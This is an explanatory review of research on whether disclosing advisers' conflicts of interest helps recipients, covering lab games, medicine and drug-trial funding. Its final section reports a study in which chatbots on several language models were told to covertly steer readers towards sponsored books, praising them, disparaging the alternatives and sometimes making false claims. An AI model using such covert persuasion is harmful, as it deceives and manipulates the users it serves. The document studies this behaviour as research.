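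The 261 participants worked in fixed pairs and estimated what four houses had sold for. Estimators had a photograph, a map and a list of features for each house, and could take as long as they liked. Advisers also knew the houses' tax valuations and what similar houses had sold for. When the experimenters required a disclosure, the adviser had to copy it by hand. From the third round, both partners learned the previous house's actual price, and advisers saw what their estimator had guessed.

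| Average | Paid for accuracy, undisclosed | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's estimate | $202,529 | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

The houses had sold for $190,384 on average, so discounting conflicted advice now usually moved estimators towards the truth. Estimators discounted significantly more when they knew about the conflict, removing about half of the inflation compared with a little over a third when they didn't. But with disclosure, the amount advisers added to their own private estimates rose from $31,351 to $51,562, and estimators earned significantly less, by over a third. Average estimates also rose, but not significantly.

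The feedback and the fixed pairs didn't noticeably protect estimators. But estimators got feedback on only two houses, whereas Jin and colleagues' receivers, who did learn, got it for 45 rounds. Cain warns against concluding that disclosure is generally counterproductive, and expects it to help experienced receivers such as institutional investors, who may know how much to discount advice.

### Why receivers correct too little

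Cain and his co-authors attribute the weak discounting partly to anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number a person has just seen. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and another that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the suggestion was random, and a fourth that its source might have been trying to influence them one way or the other. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, but the warnings had no significant effect.

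Warnings from an authority may not help either. In a mock trial by Hastie, Schkade and Payne that Cain describes, the plaintiff's lawyer suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million in one version and $50 million to $150 million in another. The judge told jurors that lawyers' recommendations were not evidence, yet the median awards were $15 million and $50 million respectively.

Receivers may also not know how large the bias is. To estimate it, they would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money and how much he cares about professional standards. Cain argues that most people think of a conflicted adviser as someone who lies deliberately, so they don't allow for advisers who have come to believe their own biased advice. In the jar study, conflicted advisers' private estimates were more than a dollar higher than those of advisers paid for accuracy, even though they lost money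 if these estimates were wrong. This is consistent with advisers persuading themselves, but the difference could be due to chance.

These explanations call for different remedies. A note saying "advisers paid this way add $7 on average" should help a great deal if estimators only lack information about the size of the bias, but it should leave much of the error in place if they are anchored. Neither the jar study nor the house study included such a note, so they can't show how much of the error each explanation accounts for.

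### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his co-authors propose two reasons why disclosure could lead advisers to exaggerate more. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice further because they expect the receiver to discount it more. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading the receiver because she has been warned.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, acknowledge a puzzle about strategic exaggeration, which is why an adviser who gains from pushing an estimate higher would wait for a disclosure before doing so. One answer is that he may not want to push it as high as possible. In the jar study, advisers' pay stopped rising once an estimate was more than $5 too high. An adviser who expects an estimator to believe him need only add a little over $5, but he has to add more if he expects her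 to discount his advice. Disclosure can also increase exaggeration in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model of credulous clients. If it halves the share of clients who are credulous, the adviser exaggerates twice as much, and each client who remains credulous makes twice the error.

The 2011 paper tested each mechanism separately. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients to ignore obvious exaggeration, which Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call "strategic restraint". The results for moral licensing were clearer. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. But they were judging advice rather than giving it, and they might not give biased advice more often just because they judge it more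 leniently.

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, report that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. They also measured how advisers expected receivers to react, to separate strategic from moral reasons why disclosure might change advice. They found little sign of either, as advisers didn't expect receivers to react drastically to disclosure and didn't find deception more acceptable because of it.

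Research on moral licensing in other settings offers only indirect support. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller found that people who had shown they were unprejudiced were more willing to express prejudice afterwards. A meta-analysis of 115 moral licensing experiments, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), puts the average effect at 0.65 standard deviations when someone was observing the participants and only 0.13 when nobody was. But these experiments concern people who have just behaved well, while the conflicted advisers in the jar and house studies had no choice about disclosing. An adviser who thinks "she knew what she was getting" is excusing himself on the grounds that the recipient was warned, which doesn't depend on his having behaved well.

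### When disclosure is harmless or helpful

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, objected that the jar experiment left out two protections that investors have. An investor who doubts her adviser can keep her money, and she may be able to have him punished. In their experiment, each investor met her adviser once and decided how much to put into a risky asset. The asset doubled her stake if she predicted an unknown value closely enough, and otherwise halved it. The adviser had better information about the value and earned more the higher her prediction was, but only if she invested.

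Some investors could pay to have the adviser penalised for bad advice, although they got no money back. A purely selfish investor would never do this, so in theory the option should make no difference. Church and Kuang expected advisers to fear being penalised anyway, because people often give up money to punish unfair treatment. When disclosure and sanctions were both available, advisers gave much less biased advice and investors predicted more accurately. Disclosure alone didn't make the advice more biased, but it didn't reduce the bias enough to solve the problem.

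The harmful effect of disclosure on advice may also depend on experience. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, initially reproduced the effect, but it shrank or even reversed as their subjects gained experience and could build reputations. In a 2006 working paper, they had suggested that the harm might be an artefact of using inexperienced subjects and might matter less among auditors and their clients. They also found that disclosure interfered with forming reputations.

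Competing advice can help receivers too. In the last study of the 2011 paper, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when an unconflicted adviser also offered an opinion. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if both advisers' incentives were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both opinions arrived together. Robertson (2011) likewise found that an unbiased adviser improved laypeople's performance more than anything else did. But laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one, so they may not seek a second opinion unless someone arranges it.

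### Reputation without disclosure

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins and let receivers choose their advisers. In each round, two advisers saw photographs of two jars and estimated each jar's value. A receiver saw only the advisers' average star ratings, picked one adviser, read his estimates, and chose a jar. The adviser earned 75 cents for being picked and another 50 cents if she chose jar A. She then learned the value of her jar and the approximate value of the other, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. The experiment ran for 29 rounds with 72 subjects, half of whom were advisers.

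Deck and Tracy measured bias by comparing advisers' estimates of the same jar when it was jar A and when it was jar B. Without disclosure, advisers showed no bias towards the jar that paid them. Each extra star raised an adviser's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points, so advisers had good reason to protect their ratings. When receivers knew about the 50 cents, advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A. Receivers didn't become more suspicious. Given the same estimates, they were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose jar A than receivers who didn't know about the conflict, perhaps partly because they wanted to help the adviser.

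A bias of 52 cents is small for jars worth about $18, and far below the $7.10 bias in the original jar study. Reputation may therefore have restrained advisers even after disclosure, though they also had much less to gain from exaggerating. Most of their earnings came from being picked. Deck and Tracy caution that ratings might not restrain an adviser who has a larger conflict, or one whose clients learn less about the option they turned down.

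Koch and Schmidt also found that reputations form more easily without disclosure. One possible reason is that clients who know about a conflict blame bad advice on the adviser's pay rather than on the adviser. If so, disclosure weakens the penalty that would otherwise keep advisers honest.

### Does the harm depend on whether lies are visible?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure make lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Feedback often revealed to the client that her adviser had lied in the previous round. Church and Kuang's advisers also knew that any figure outside a certain range was wrong. If the investor chose to impose a penalty, the experiment punished bad advice automatically,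 even if she couldn't tell that her adviser had lied. But an adviser guessing the value of a jar or a house can always claim that he believed his figure.

| Experiment | What might restrain the adviser | Could he plausibly deny lying? | Advice after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | Little | Yes | More biased |
| House prices | The same client for four rounds | Yes | More biased |
| Deck and Tracy | Star ratings | Yes | More biased |
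| Koch and Schmidt | Feedback and reputation | Often not | More biased at first, but not with experience |
| Church and Kuang, no sanctions | The client may not invest | Not if outside the range | No more biased |
| Church and Kuang, sanctions | Costly but certain penalties | Not if outside the range | Much less biased |

The pattern fits their argument. Deck and Tracy's experiment is especially useful because it combined reputation with deniability, and disclosure still made the advice more biased. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and Cain and Banker don't discuss Ismayilov and Potters, who found no effect. Church and Kuang concede that sanctions would be less effective where bad advice might be put down to bad luck.

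In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increases it when they think the norm is to put themselves first. This might explain why anonymous students in a guessing game exaggerated more when their conflicts were disclosed. Cain and Banker object that in some of Sah's studies, the medical advisers knew they were recommending the worse option, while the financial advisers could plausibly deny it. They say that where Sah removed this difference, the results show that disclosure reduces deliberate lying under medical norms, not that it reduces bias.

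They argue that most conflicted doctors are sincere and biased unintentionally, which raises a problem for the original experiments too. Conflicted advisers in the jar study said $24.16 after privately estimating $16.95, so they evidently knew they were exaggerating, even though estimators couldn't prove it. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug may feel no guilt for disclosure to relieve. He could still exaggerate the drug's benefits to overcome a patient's doubts, but neither study shows how a sincere adviser would react to disclosing a conflict.

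In all these experiments, the researchers also decided who had a conflict. Outside the laboratory, an adviser can avoid having to disclose a payment by refusing it. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when disclosure rules in areas such as health and safety work, it is usually because the people who must disclose change their behaviour, not because the audience uses the information better. An experiment that assigns conflicts to advisers cannot detect this benefit, so it may make disclosure look worse than it is.

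## Trust and pressure after a conflict is disclosed in medicine and finance

The students who guessed the value of a jar of coins never met their advisers. An investor or a patient usually meets her adviser or doctor in person, and she may care what he thinks of her. Suppose a financial adviser tells a client that he earns a bonus if she buys the fund he recommends. This gives her a reason to doubt the recommendation, but she also knows that refusing will cost him money and that he will see her refuse.

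### Following advice that one no longer trusts

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*, 2013) recreated this situation in six experiments with 585 pairs of strangers. In the first, an adviser recommended one of two lotteries to a chooser, who then picked one while the adviser watched. Each lottery was a die roll with a prize for every number. Lottery A's prizes included a $20 voucher and two $5 gift cards, while lottery B's included three vouchers or cards worth $5 each. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. Choosers saw both lists of prizes, so they could tell which lottery was better without advice.

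Some advisers won a roll of their own whichever lottery the chooser took. Nearly all of them recommended A, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers won a roll only if the chooser took B, and 82% of them recommended B. The experimenters made some of these conflicted advisers copy a statement of what they stood to gain and told the rest not to mention it. The table shows the share of choosers who took the worse lottery after a conflicted adviser recommended it, in this experiment and three later versions.

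| Version | Conflict undisclosed | Adviser discloses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 81% |
| Top prize of $50 | 36% | 82% |
| One prize in each lottery known only to the adviser | 64% | 87% |
| Chooser decides after the adviser has left | 15% | 59% |

Disclosure made choosers follow bad advice more often in every version, although it also made them trust the advice less. In the first experiment, choosers agreed less that their adviser had put their interests first when he disclosed his conflict (2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when he didn't). They agreed more that they wanted to help him (3.44 compared with 3.03) and that turning him down was uncomfortable (3.14 compared with 2.57). They were also less pleased with their choices.

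So their trust moved in the direction a Bayesian's would, and their actions moved the other way. Most choosers with conflicted advisers took B, although as a group they rated A as more attractive. Someone who saw only their choices would conclude that disclosure had made them more credulous, and a correction share calculated from those choices would be badly wrong. (Small investors who took analysts' ratings literally traded with no analyst watching, so this kind of pressure is unlikely to explain what they did.)

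Sah and colleagues call this pressure to comply the panhandler effect. When an adviser discloses "I gain if you choose B", the chooser hears a request, "please choose B, because it will help me". She gives in, much as people give to a beggar they would have crossed the street to avoid.

Ordinary generosity could also explain why choosers took B in the first experiment. A chooser who took B gave up about $2.50 in vouchers on average, while her adviser gained a roll worth about $5 if he chose lottery A for himself. Plenty of people would happily do that for a stranger. But these choosers weren't happy about it, and they didn't rate advisers who disclosed as more honest, so they probably weren't rewarding candour either. Better evidence comes from experiments that kept the adviser's gain the same and changed only how the chooser learned of it or where she decided.

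### What takes the pressure away

In the fourth experiment, every chooser knew about the conflict. When the adviser disclosed it himself, 92% of the choosers he advised to take B did so. When the experimenters disclosed it in a private note that said the adviser knew the chooser was being told, 72% did. When the note said he didn't know, 47% did. Trust was about the same in all three groups, so it seems to depend on the information, while compliance also depends on who discloses it and whether the adviser knows the chooser has it.

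A chance to reconsider also helped. In the fifth experiment, 88% of choosers took B in front of an adviser who had recommended it and disclosed his conflict. After he left, the experimenters let them choose again, and only 50% stayed with B. Without disclosure, 28% took B in front of the adviser, and none of them changed their minds.

These remedies work less well than they first appear to. Even when choosers decided in private from the start, 59% of those who knew about the conflict took the worse lottery, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Some pressure may have lingered, since the adviser would find out days later whether he had earned a voucher. But generosity would produce the same gap, because only the choosers who knew about the conflict knew that taking the worse lottery would help the adviser. When a confidential note disclosed the conflict, 47% followed bad advice, close to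 the 53% who did so without any disclosure in the first experiment, where the prizes were similar. Removing the pressure seems to have made disclosure harmless in that case, but not protective.

The chooser may also worry about what a refusal implies. A patient who turns down a treatment just after her doctor mentions a payment from its manufacturer seems to be accusing him of taking a bribe. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) found that this worry persists whether the disclosure is voluntary or required by law and whether the conflict is large or small. Its persistence when the conflict is small helps to distinguish it from the wish to do the adviser a favour, which should weaken when he has little to gain. The worry diminishes when somebody else discloses the conflict. Cain and Banker add that people comply less when they can leave quietly, hide their refusal, or give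 a reason other than distrust.

The lotteries involved little money, and a client with her savings at stake might find it easier to refuse. Raising the stakes in the second experiment did make choosers more careful, but only when they didn't know about the conflict. With disclosure, compliance stayed at about 80%. But taking B still cost only about $5 on average, far less than an unnecessary operation. Sah and colleagues reply that advisers with more to gain would also push harder, and that an existing relationship would make refusal more awkward.

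### Under-discounting when candour or payment looks like a good sign

Unlike choosers in the lottery experiments, who became warier, some patients trust an adviser more after he admits a bias. Men with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, radiation and monitoring, and surgeons sometimes volunteer that surgeons tend to favour surgery. In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied transcripts of such consultations at Veterans Affairs hospitals and then ran an experiment.

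University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) reports that surgeons acknowledged a bias in 35 of 219 consultations. Of the men in those consultations, 25 (71%) then leaned towards surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184 (about a quarter). The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand. But surgeons who disclosed a bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so the transcripts can't show how much of the difference came from the disclosure.

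In one experiment, 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor play a surgeon who described surgery and radiation. When he admitted a bias towards surgery, more of the men recognised the bias (66%, compared with 40% when he didn't), but more also chose surgery (74% compared with 64%).

How much should a surgeon's recommendation count? University of Utah Health mentions a survey in which 79% of surgeons said they would choose surgery if they had the disease themselves, while 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. Suppose a patient thinks that surgery and radiation are equally likely to suit him better. Suppose also that surgeons recommend surgery to 95% of the men it suits better and 63% of the rest, which averages 79%. After a surgeon recommends surgery, the patient's belief that it suits him better should be

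0.95 / (0.95 + 0.63) = 0.60

He should therefore move only slightly from his prior of 0.5. A patient who already knew about surgeons' bias would learn nothing from the admission, but one who hadn't known should become less inclined towards surgery.

The men who became more trusting have a partial defence. If careful surgeons admit the bias more often than careless ones, the admission is evidence that a surgeon is careful. For example, suppose half of surgeons are careful, and 60% of careful surgeons and 20% of careless ones mention the bias. A patient whose surgeon mentions it should then put the chance that the surgeon is careful at 75%. This reasoning would fail if the law required every surgeon to make the same statement. The admission also shows only that the surgeon means well. The survey suggests that most surgeons sincerely prefer surgery, and a sincere surgeon can still overrate it.

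Readers can also take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, tested short, clear disclosures in blog posts in one field study and five experiments. Readers who saw a disclosure trusted the blogger more and thought better of both his recommendation and his sponsor. The researchers think readers used the disclosure as a mental shortcut for judging how much the blogger knew, and did so automatically rather than deliberately. The effect probably depends on the setting, because a meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues found that sponsorship labels slightly lowered credibility on average.

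Payment can be evidence of expertise, since a company has reason to hire consultants who know their field. A client who hears that her financial adviser owns shares in a fund may also conclude that he has studied it. A Bayesian client would then think him better informed but less impartial, so her trust could rise or fall. If the blog readers made a mistake, it was to treat the disclosure as evidence of expertise but not of bias.

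### No response from patients

In the test closest to ordinary medical practice, patients showed almost no reaction to the disclosure. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, studied 1,903 outpatients at a large American academic hospital who had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients received reminder letters that disclosed these payments, with or without an explanation of the risks or benefits of such ties. The others received letters without the disclosure.

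Patients who received the disclosure missed or cancelled appointments no more often than the others. Among the 867 who completed a survey after their visit, those who had received the disclosure knew significantly more about their doctors' financial ties. But they trusted their doctors and the hospital about as much as the other patients, and explaining the risks made no significant difference.

This disclosure met most of the conditions that had reduced pressure in the lottery experiments. It came from the hospital, and patients could read it at home before seeing the doctor. In the lottery experiments, trust fell no matter who made the disclosure, but it didn't measurably fall here. One possible reason is that people in the lottery experiments knew exactly which choice would benefit their adviser, whereas a patient who learns that her cardiologist earned $20,000 from industry doesn't know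 whether the money is related to the pills he prescribes for her. Sah and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many patients accepted that payments might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine them influencing their own doctor.

The lack of response is not necessarily a mistake. A patient might sensibly keep her appointment and continue to trust her doctor's diagnosis, but ask one more question about an expensive new drug. Neither attendance nor a general rating of trust would capture that extra question. Still, Rose and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not a cure-all if it is meant to make patients allow for possible bias when making decisions.

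### Over-discounting by doctors who read drug trials

Doctors are receivers when they read research that a drug company has paid for. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave American internists abstracts of made-up trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the abstract disclosed about its funding. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 internists took part.

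The internists distinguished well between strong and weak trials. They were also less willing to believe and act on a trial if a company had funded it, however rigorous it was. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought credibility should depend primarily on a trial's rigour, not on who paid for it. An editorial in the same journal agreed. NEJM Clinician was more sympathetic to the internists and attributed their scepticism to past events.

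The researchers' argument doesn't account for trials that a company may have run and concealed. Suppose a doctor gives a drug a 50% chance of working, and a rigorous trial succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the company ran one trial and would have published it whatever the result, her belief after a success should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 0.94. If it ran three and would have published only a successful one, the chance of at least one success is 0.992 for a drug that works and 0.143 for one that doesn't. Her belief should be 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.143), or 0.87.

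Some discount for funding is therefore right even when the published trial has no flaws, but in this example it is small, and a doctor who dismissed the trial would be ignoring good evidence. The internists' ratings of their confidence and willingness to prescribe can't be converted into probabilities, so it isn't clear whether they discounted the good trials too much.

Two later experiments make it doubtful that doctors usually react this strongly. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took 75 abstracts of real company-funded drug trials that favoured the new treatment. They asked 354 French general practitioners to read one abstract each and rate their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10.

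| Compared with an abstract that mentions neither funding nor conflicts | Change in confidence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Names the company that paid | +0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| Names the company and lists the authors' ties to it | −0.4 | −1.3 to 0.4 |

Neither change is statistically significant, though the experiment can't rule out a fall of about a point. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* also found that disclosing industry funding had no effect on how reliable or relevant Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic was. They read the abstract more critically when the result was positive. The researchers noted a striking gap between the psychiatrists' attitudes to the drug industry and their indifference to the funding statement.

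Differences in design may explain some of the conflict with the American results. Kesselheim and colleagues' internists knew that the study was about funding disclosures, which would have drawn their attention to the funding line. The French doctors knew only that the researchers were interested in how they interpreted an abstract. Some of them may also have assumed that a company had paid for any drug trial, in which case they learned nothing new from the funding line. A doctor who already discounts every drug trial by the right amount would show no effect of disclosure.

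### Discounting the wrong party

When disclosure reveals that some senders have conflicts, receivers may start to distrust senders who have none. American law requires manufacturers to report payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compares changes in trust among 1,244 people in most of the country with changes among 144 people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already had their own disclosure laws.

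After the database opened, trust in the medical profession as a whole fell by 0.35 points relative to those three states (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). This fall is small compared with the gap of about five points by which people had rated their own doctor above the profession on the same scale. The comparison group is also small. Much of the news coverage concerned very large payments to a minority of doctors.

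Suppose 10 of 100 doctors take large payments, and a patient responds by trusting all 100 slightly less. She discounts the advice of 90 of them too much and that of the other 10 too little. She resembles the coarse thinkers described by Mullainathan and co-authors, who judge honest and dishonest sources as a single category. Yet her response is partly reasonable. If she had underestimated how common payments were and doesn't know which doctors receive them, a Bayesian in her position would also trust a typical doctor less. She errs if she doesn't look up her own doctor when that would be easy, or if she still distrusts him after finding that he takes nothing.

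### Advisers who refuse the conflict

So far the case for disclosure looks weak, because receivers either don't use the information or misuse it. But disclosure may also lead advisers to turn down payments they would have to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested this in *Nothing to Declare* with a guessing game. An adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The receiver saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 if her estimate was within 10 dots of the true number.

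In the first experiment, advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, since all of them earned more if the receiver guessed too high. Disclosure made things worse, as in the coin-jar study. Advisers exaggerated by 92 dots on average instead of 29, and receivers earned $0.65 instead of $1.37. Receivers who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but on average they didn't discount it at all, and their estimates were 100 dots too high.

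Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose between earning $5 if the receiver guessed accurately and $10 if the receiver guessed at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The share of receivers who guessed accurately rose from 14% without disclosure to 35% with it. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average, and most of them gave ethical reasons for refusing.

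A larger experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who accepted the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average exaggeration, in dots | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Receivers who guessed within 10 dots | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Receivers' average earnings | $1.49 | $2.53 | $2.59 |

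Mandatory disclosure helped here because fewer advisers accepted the conflict, not because receivers became better at allowing for it. Advisers who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it. Their receivers discounted the advice by 54 dots without disclosure and 53 with it, so there is no sign that knowing about the conflict made receivers more sceptical. The second figure is rough, because only 14 advisers accepted the conflict under mandatory disclosure.

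Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, much as the unraveling argument predicts. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so, which made silence suspicious. More than half of those who accepted it also disclosed it, though most cited ethical reasons and only 18% said that the receiver would infer the conflict anyway. The experimenters told receivers when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing, whereas a real client might not notice the omission.

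Sah and Loewenstein report similar cases outside the laboratory. Carmakers improved their designs after regulators made them publish rollover ratings, and drug companies' marketing spending in the District of Columbia, including gifts to doctors, trended downwards from 2007 to 2010 under mandatory disclosure. They can't tell whether the doctors or the companies cut back. They also point out that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the temptation is greater, since accepting a free holiday looks worse than accepting a free pen.

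However, research on doctors' prescribing by Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, cited by Sah and colleagues, suggests that disclosure laws are unlikely to deter doctors much or make them less biased. Doctors also can't refuse some conflicts. A surgeon can turn down a consulting fee, but his training will still incline him towards surgery, and a patient who hears him admit this has to correct for it herself.

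## How people respond to AI systems that steer them

Unlike a doctor, a shopping assistant built on a language model can't refuse a conflict of interest. The company that runs it sets its objective in a system prompt, a set of instructions that customers don't see. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

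Experimenters can write an AI sender's system prompt themselves, so they know what the sender is trying to achieve. They can set a human adviser's pay, but they can't control how the adviser responds to it.

### Choosing a book with a persuasive assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American eBook readers each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. A computer randomly selected a fifth of the books each reader saw and designated them as sponsored.

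Some readers used an ordinary search page, which listed the sponsored books first. The others told a chatbot what they liked, and it showed them five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek v3.2 (DeepSeek) or Qwen3 235b (Alibaba).

The researchers used four versions of the chatbot. In the neutral version, they told the model to ignore sponsorship, and readers saw the catalogue's own descriptions. In the persuasive version, they told the model to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book without revealing this, and it wrote the descriptions itself. The third version was equally persuasive, but the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In the fourth, they told the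 model to persuade so subtly that readers wouldn't notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with warning and labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 39.9% | 35.1% |
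| Persuasive chat that hides its intent | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 14.6% | 9.5% |

(Accuracy is the share of the books a reader named that were really sponsored, averaged over all readers. Those who noticed no bias count as zero.)

The share of readers who chose a sponsored book did not differ significantly between search and neutral chat, so the chat format made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade more than doubled that share. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

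The persuasive chatbot used 67 more words on average to describe sponsored books than other books, and its descriptions of sponsored books nearly always contained superlatives or emotional language. It was also much more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's own tastes. It was far more likely to attach caveats to the other books than to sponsored ones (by 55 percentage points), and to describe them so flatly that they sounded dull (by 42 points).

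Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticized the alternatives more. Extra praise for the sponsored book made no detectable difference, perhaps because almost every conversation included it. These are only correlations, because the chatbot adapted its tactics to each conversation and some readers may have been easier to persuade regardless of tactic.

### What a sophisticated reader would do

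Suppose one of the five books on the screen would suit a reader best, and each is equally likely to be that book. The persuasive chatbot praises the sponsored book whether or not it is the best. Its praise is therefore no evidence of quality, and a reader who knows this policy should still put the chance that the praised book is best at 1 in 5. She should choose by whatever else she knows, such as the author, the genre or the ratings. Because sponsorship is random, she will then choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

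She should also disregard the chatbot's caveats about the other four books. If she discounts only its praise for the labelled book, she has corrected for only part of its policy. A flat description is harder to correct for because it leaves out what would have made the book appealing and contains no claim to doubt. People in Enke's experiment often overlooked missing evidence even when they knew the rule that determined which evidence they saw.

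A reader who doesn't know about the sponsorship is in a different position. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot is honest and praises the best book, and otherwise that it praises a random one. The probability that the praised book is best is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

She should take the praised book unless she has good reason to prefer another. Even if she gives the chatbot only a 10% chance of being honest, the praised book has a 28% chance of being best, compared with 18% for each of the others. So the 61.2% who chose a sponsored book in the unlabelled version may have reasoned well from the little they knew about the sender. The labelled version is a better test of whether people discount a motive they know about.

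### How much the warning and labels corrected

A correction share can use the unlabelled persuasive chat as the naive level and neutral chat as the fully discounted level. Neutral chat is a better benchmark than 20% because it also puts the sponsored book first, and people may pick the first item for convenience.

(61.2 − 55.5) / (61.2 − 26.8) = 5.7 / 34.4 = 0.17

The 5.7-point difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. If we treat the other rates as exact, the correction share could range from slightly below zero to 0.37. Salvi and colleagues also ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, so this comparison is between separately recruited groups.

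The calculation assumes that the chatbot's persuasive text gave readers no true and useful information. But if the chatbot tells someone who loves sea stories that a novel takes place on a whaling ship, it has given her a good reason to choose it. If true information alone would have brought sponsored choices up to 40%, the correction share would be 5.7/21.2, or 0.27. However, the chatbot also often made claims about a sponsored book's reception that readers couldn't check, and occasionally made false ones.

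It also assumes that readers in the unlabelled version took what they read at face value. Some of the 22.3% who noticed bias may already have resisted it, so 0.17 measures only the discounting that the warning and labels added.

A third assumption is that readers understood that sponsorship was unrelated to quality. They were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, but they could reasonably suppose that publishers pay to promote their better ones. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. A reader who took the label as a weak sign of quality was wrong about this catalogue, but might be right in an ordinary shop.

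Finally, choices are a crude measure of belief. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, so several of the five might have suited a reader about equally well. She could discount most of the praise and still choose between them based on what remained. Her correction share would be high if she had rated each book, but judged by her choice, she would count as not having corrected at all.

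The labels had little effect because readers made little use of them. In research on human advisers, disclosure can backfire when advisers respond by exaggerating more, but the chatbot used nearly the same tactics with and without labels.

### What people noticed

Most readers did not notice the steering. In the unlabelled persuasive version, 22.3% reported bias, but so did about 11% of those who used search or neutral chat. Readers in those two comparison groups named the promoted books little better than chance, so many of their reports were probably false alarms. The persuasion itself may therefore have alerted only about one reader in nine.

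Readers who noticed bias in the persuasive version named the right books 80% of the time, so most readers failed because they never became suspicious. This fits Levine's view that people assume a message is honest until something makes them doubt it.

With the warning and labels, 39.9% said they had noticed bias. That seems low for people who had read that the chatbot would promote books, but they were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and some might not describe open promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. A label on an ordinary search result marks off a block of paid content, whereas here the chatbot promoted the labelled book and also criticized the others.

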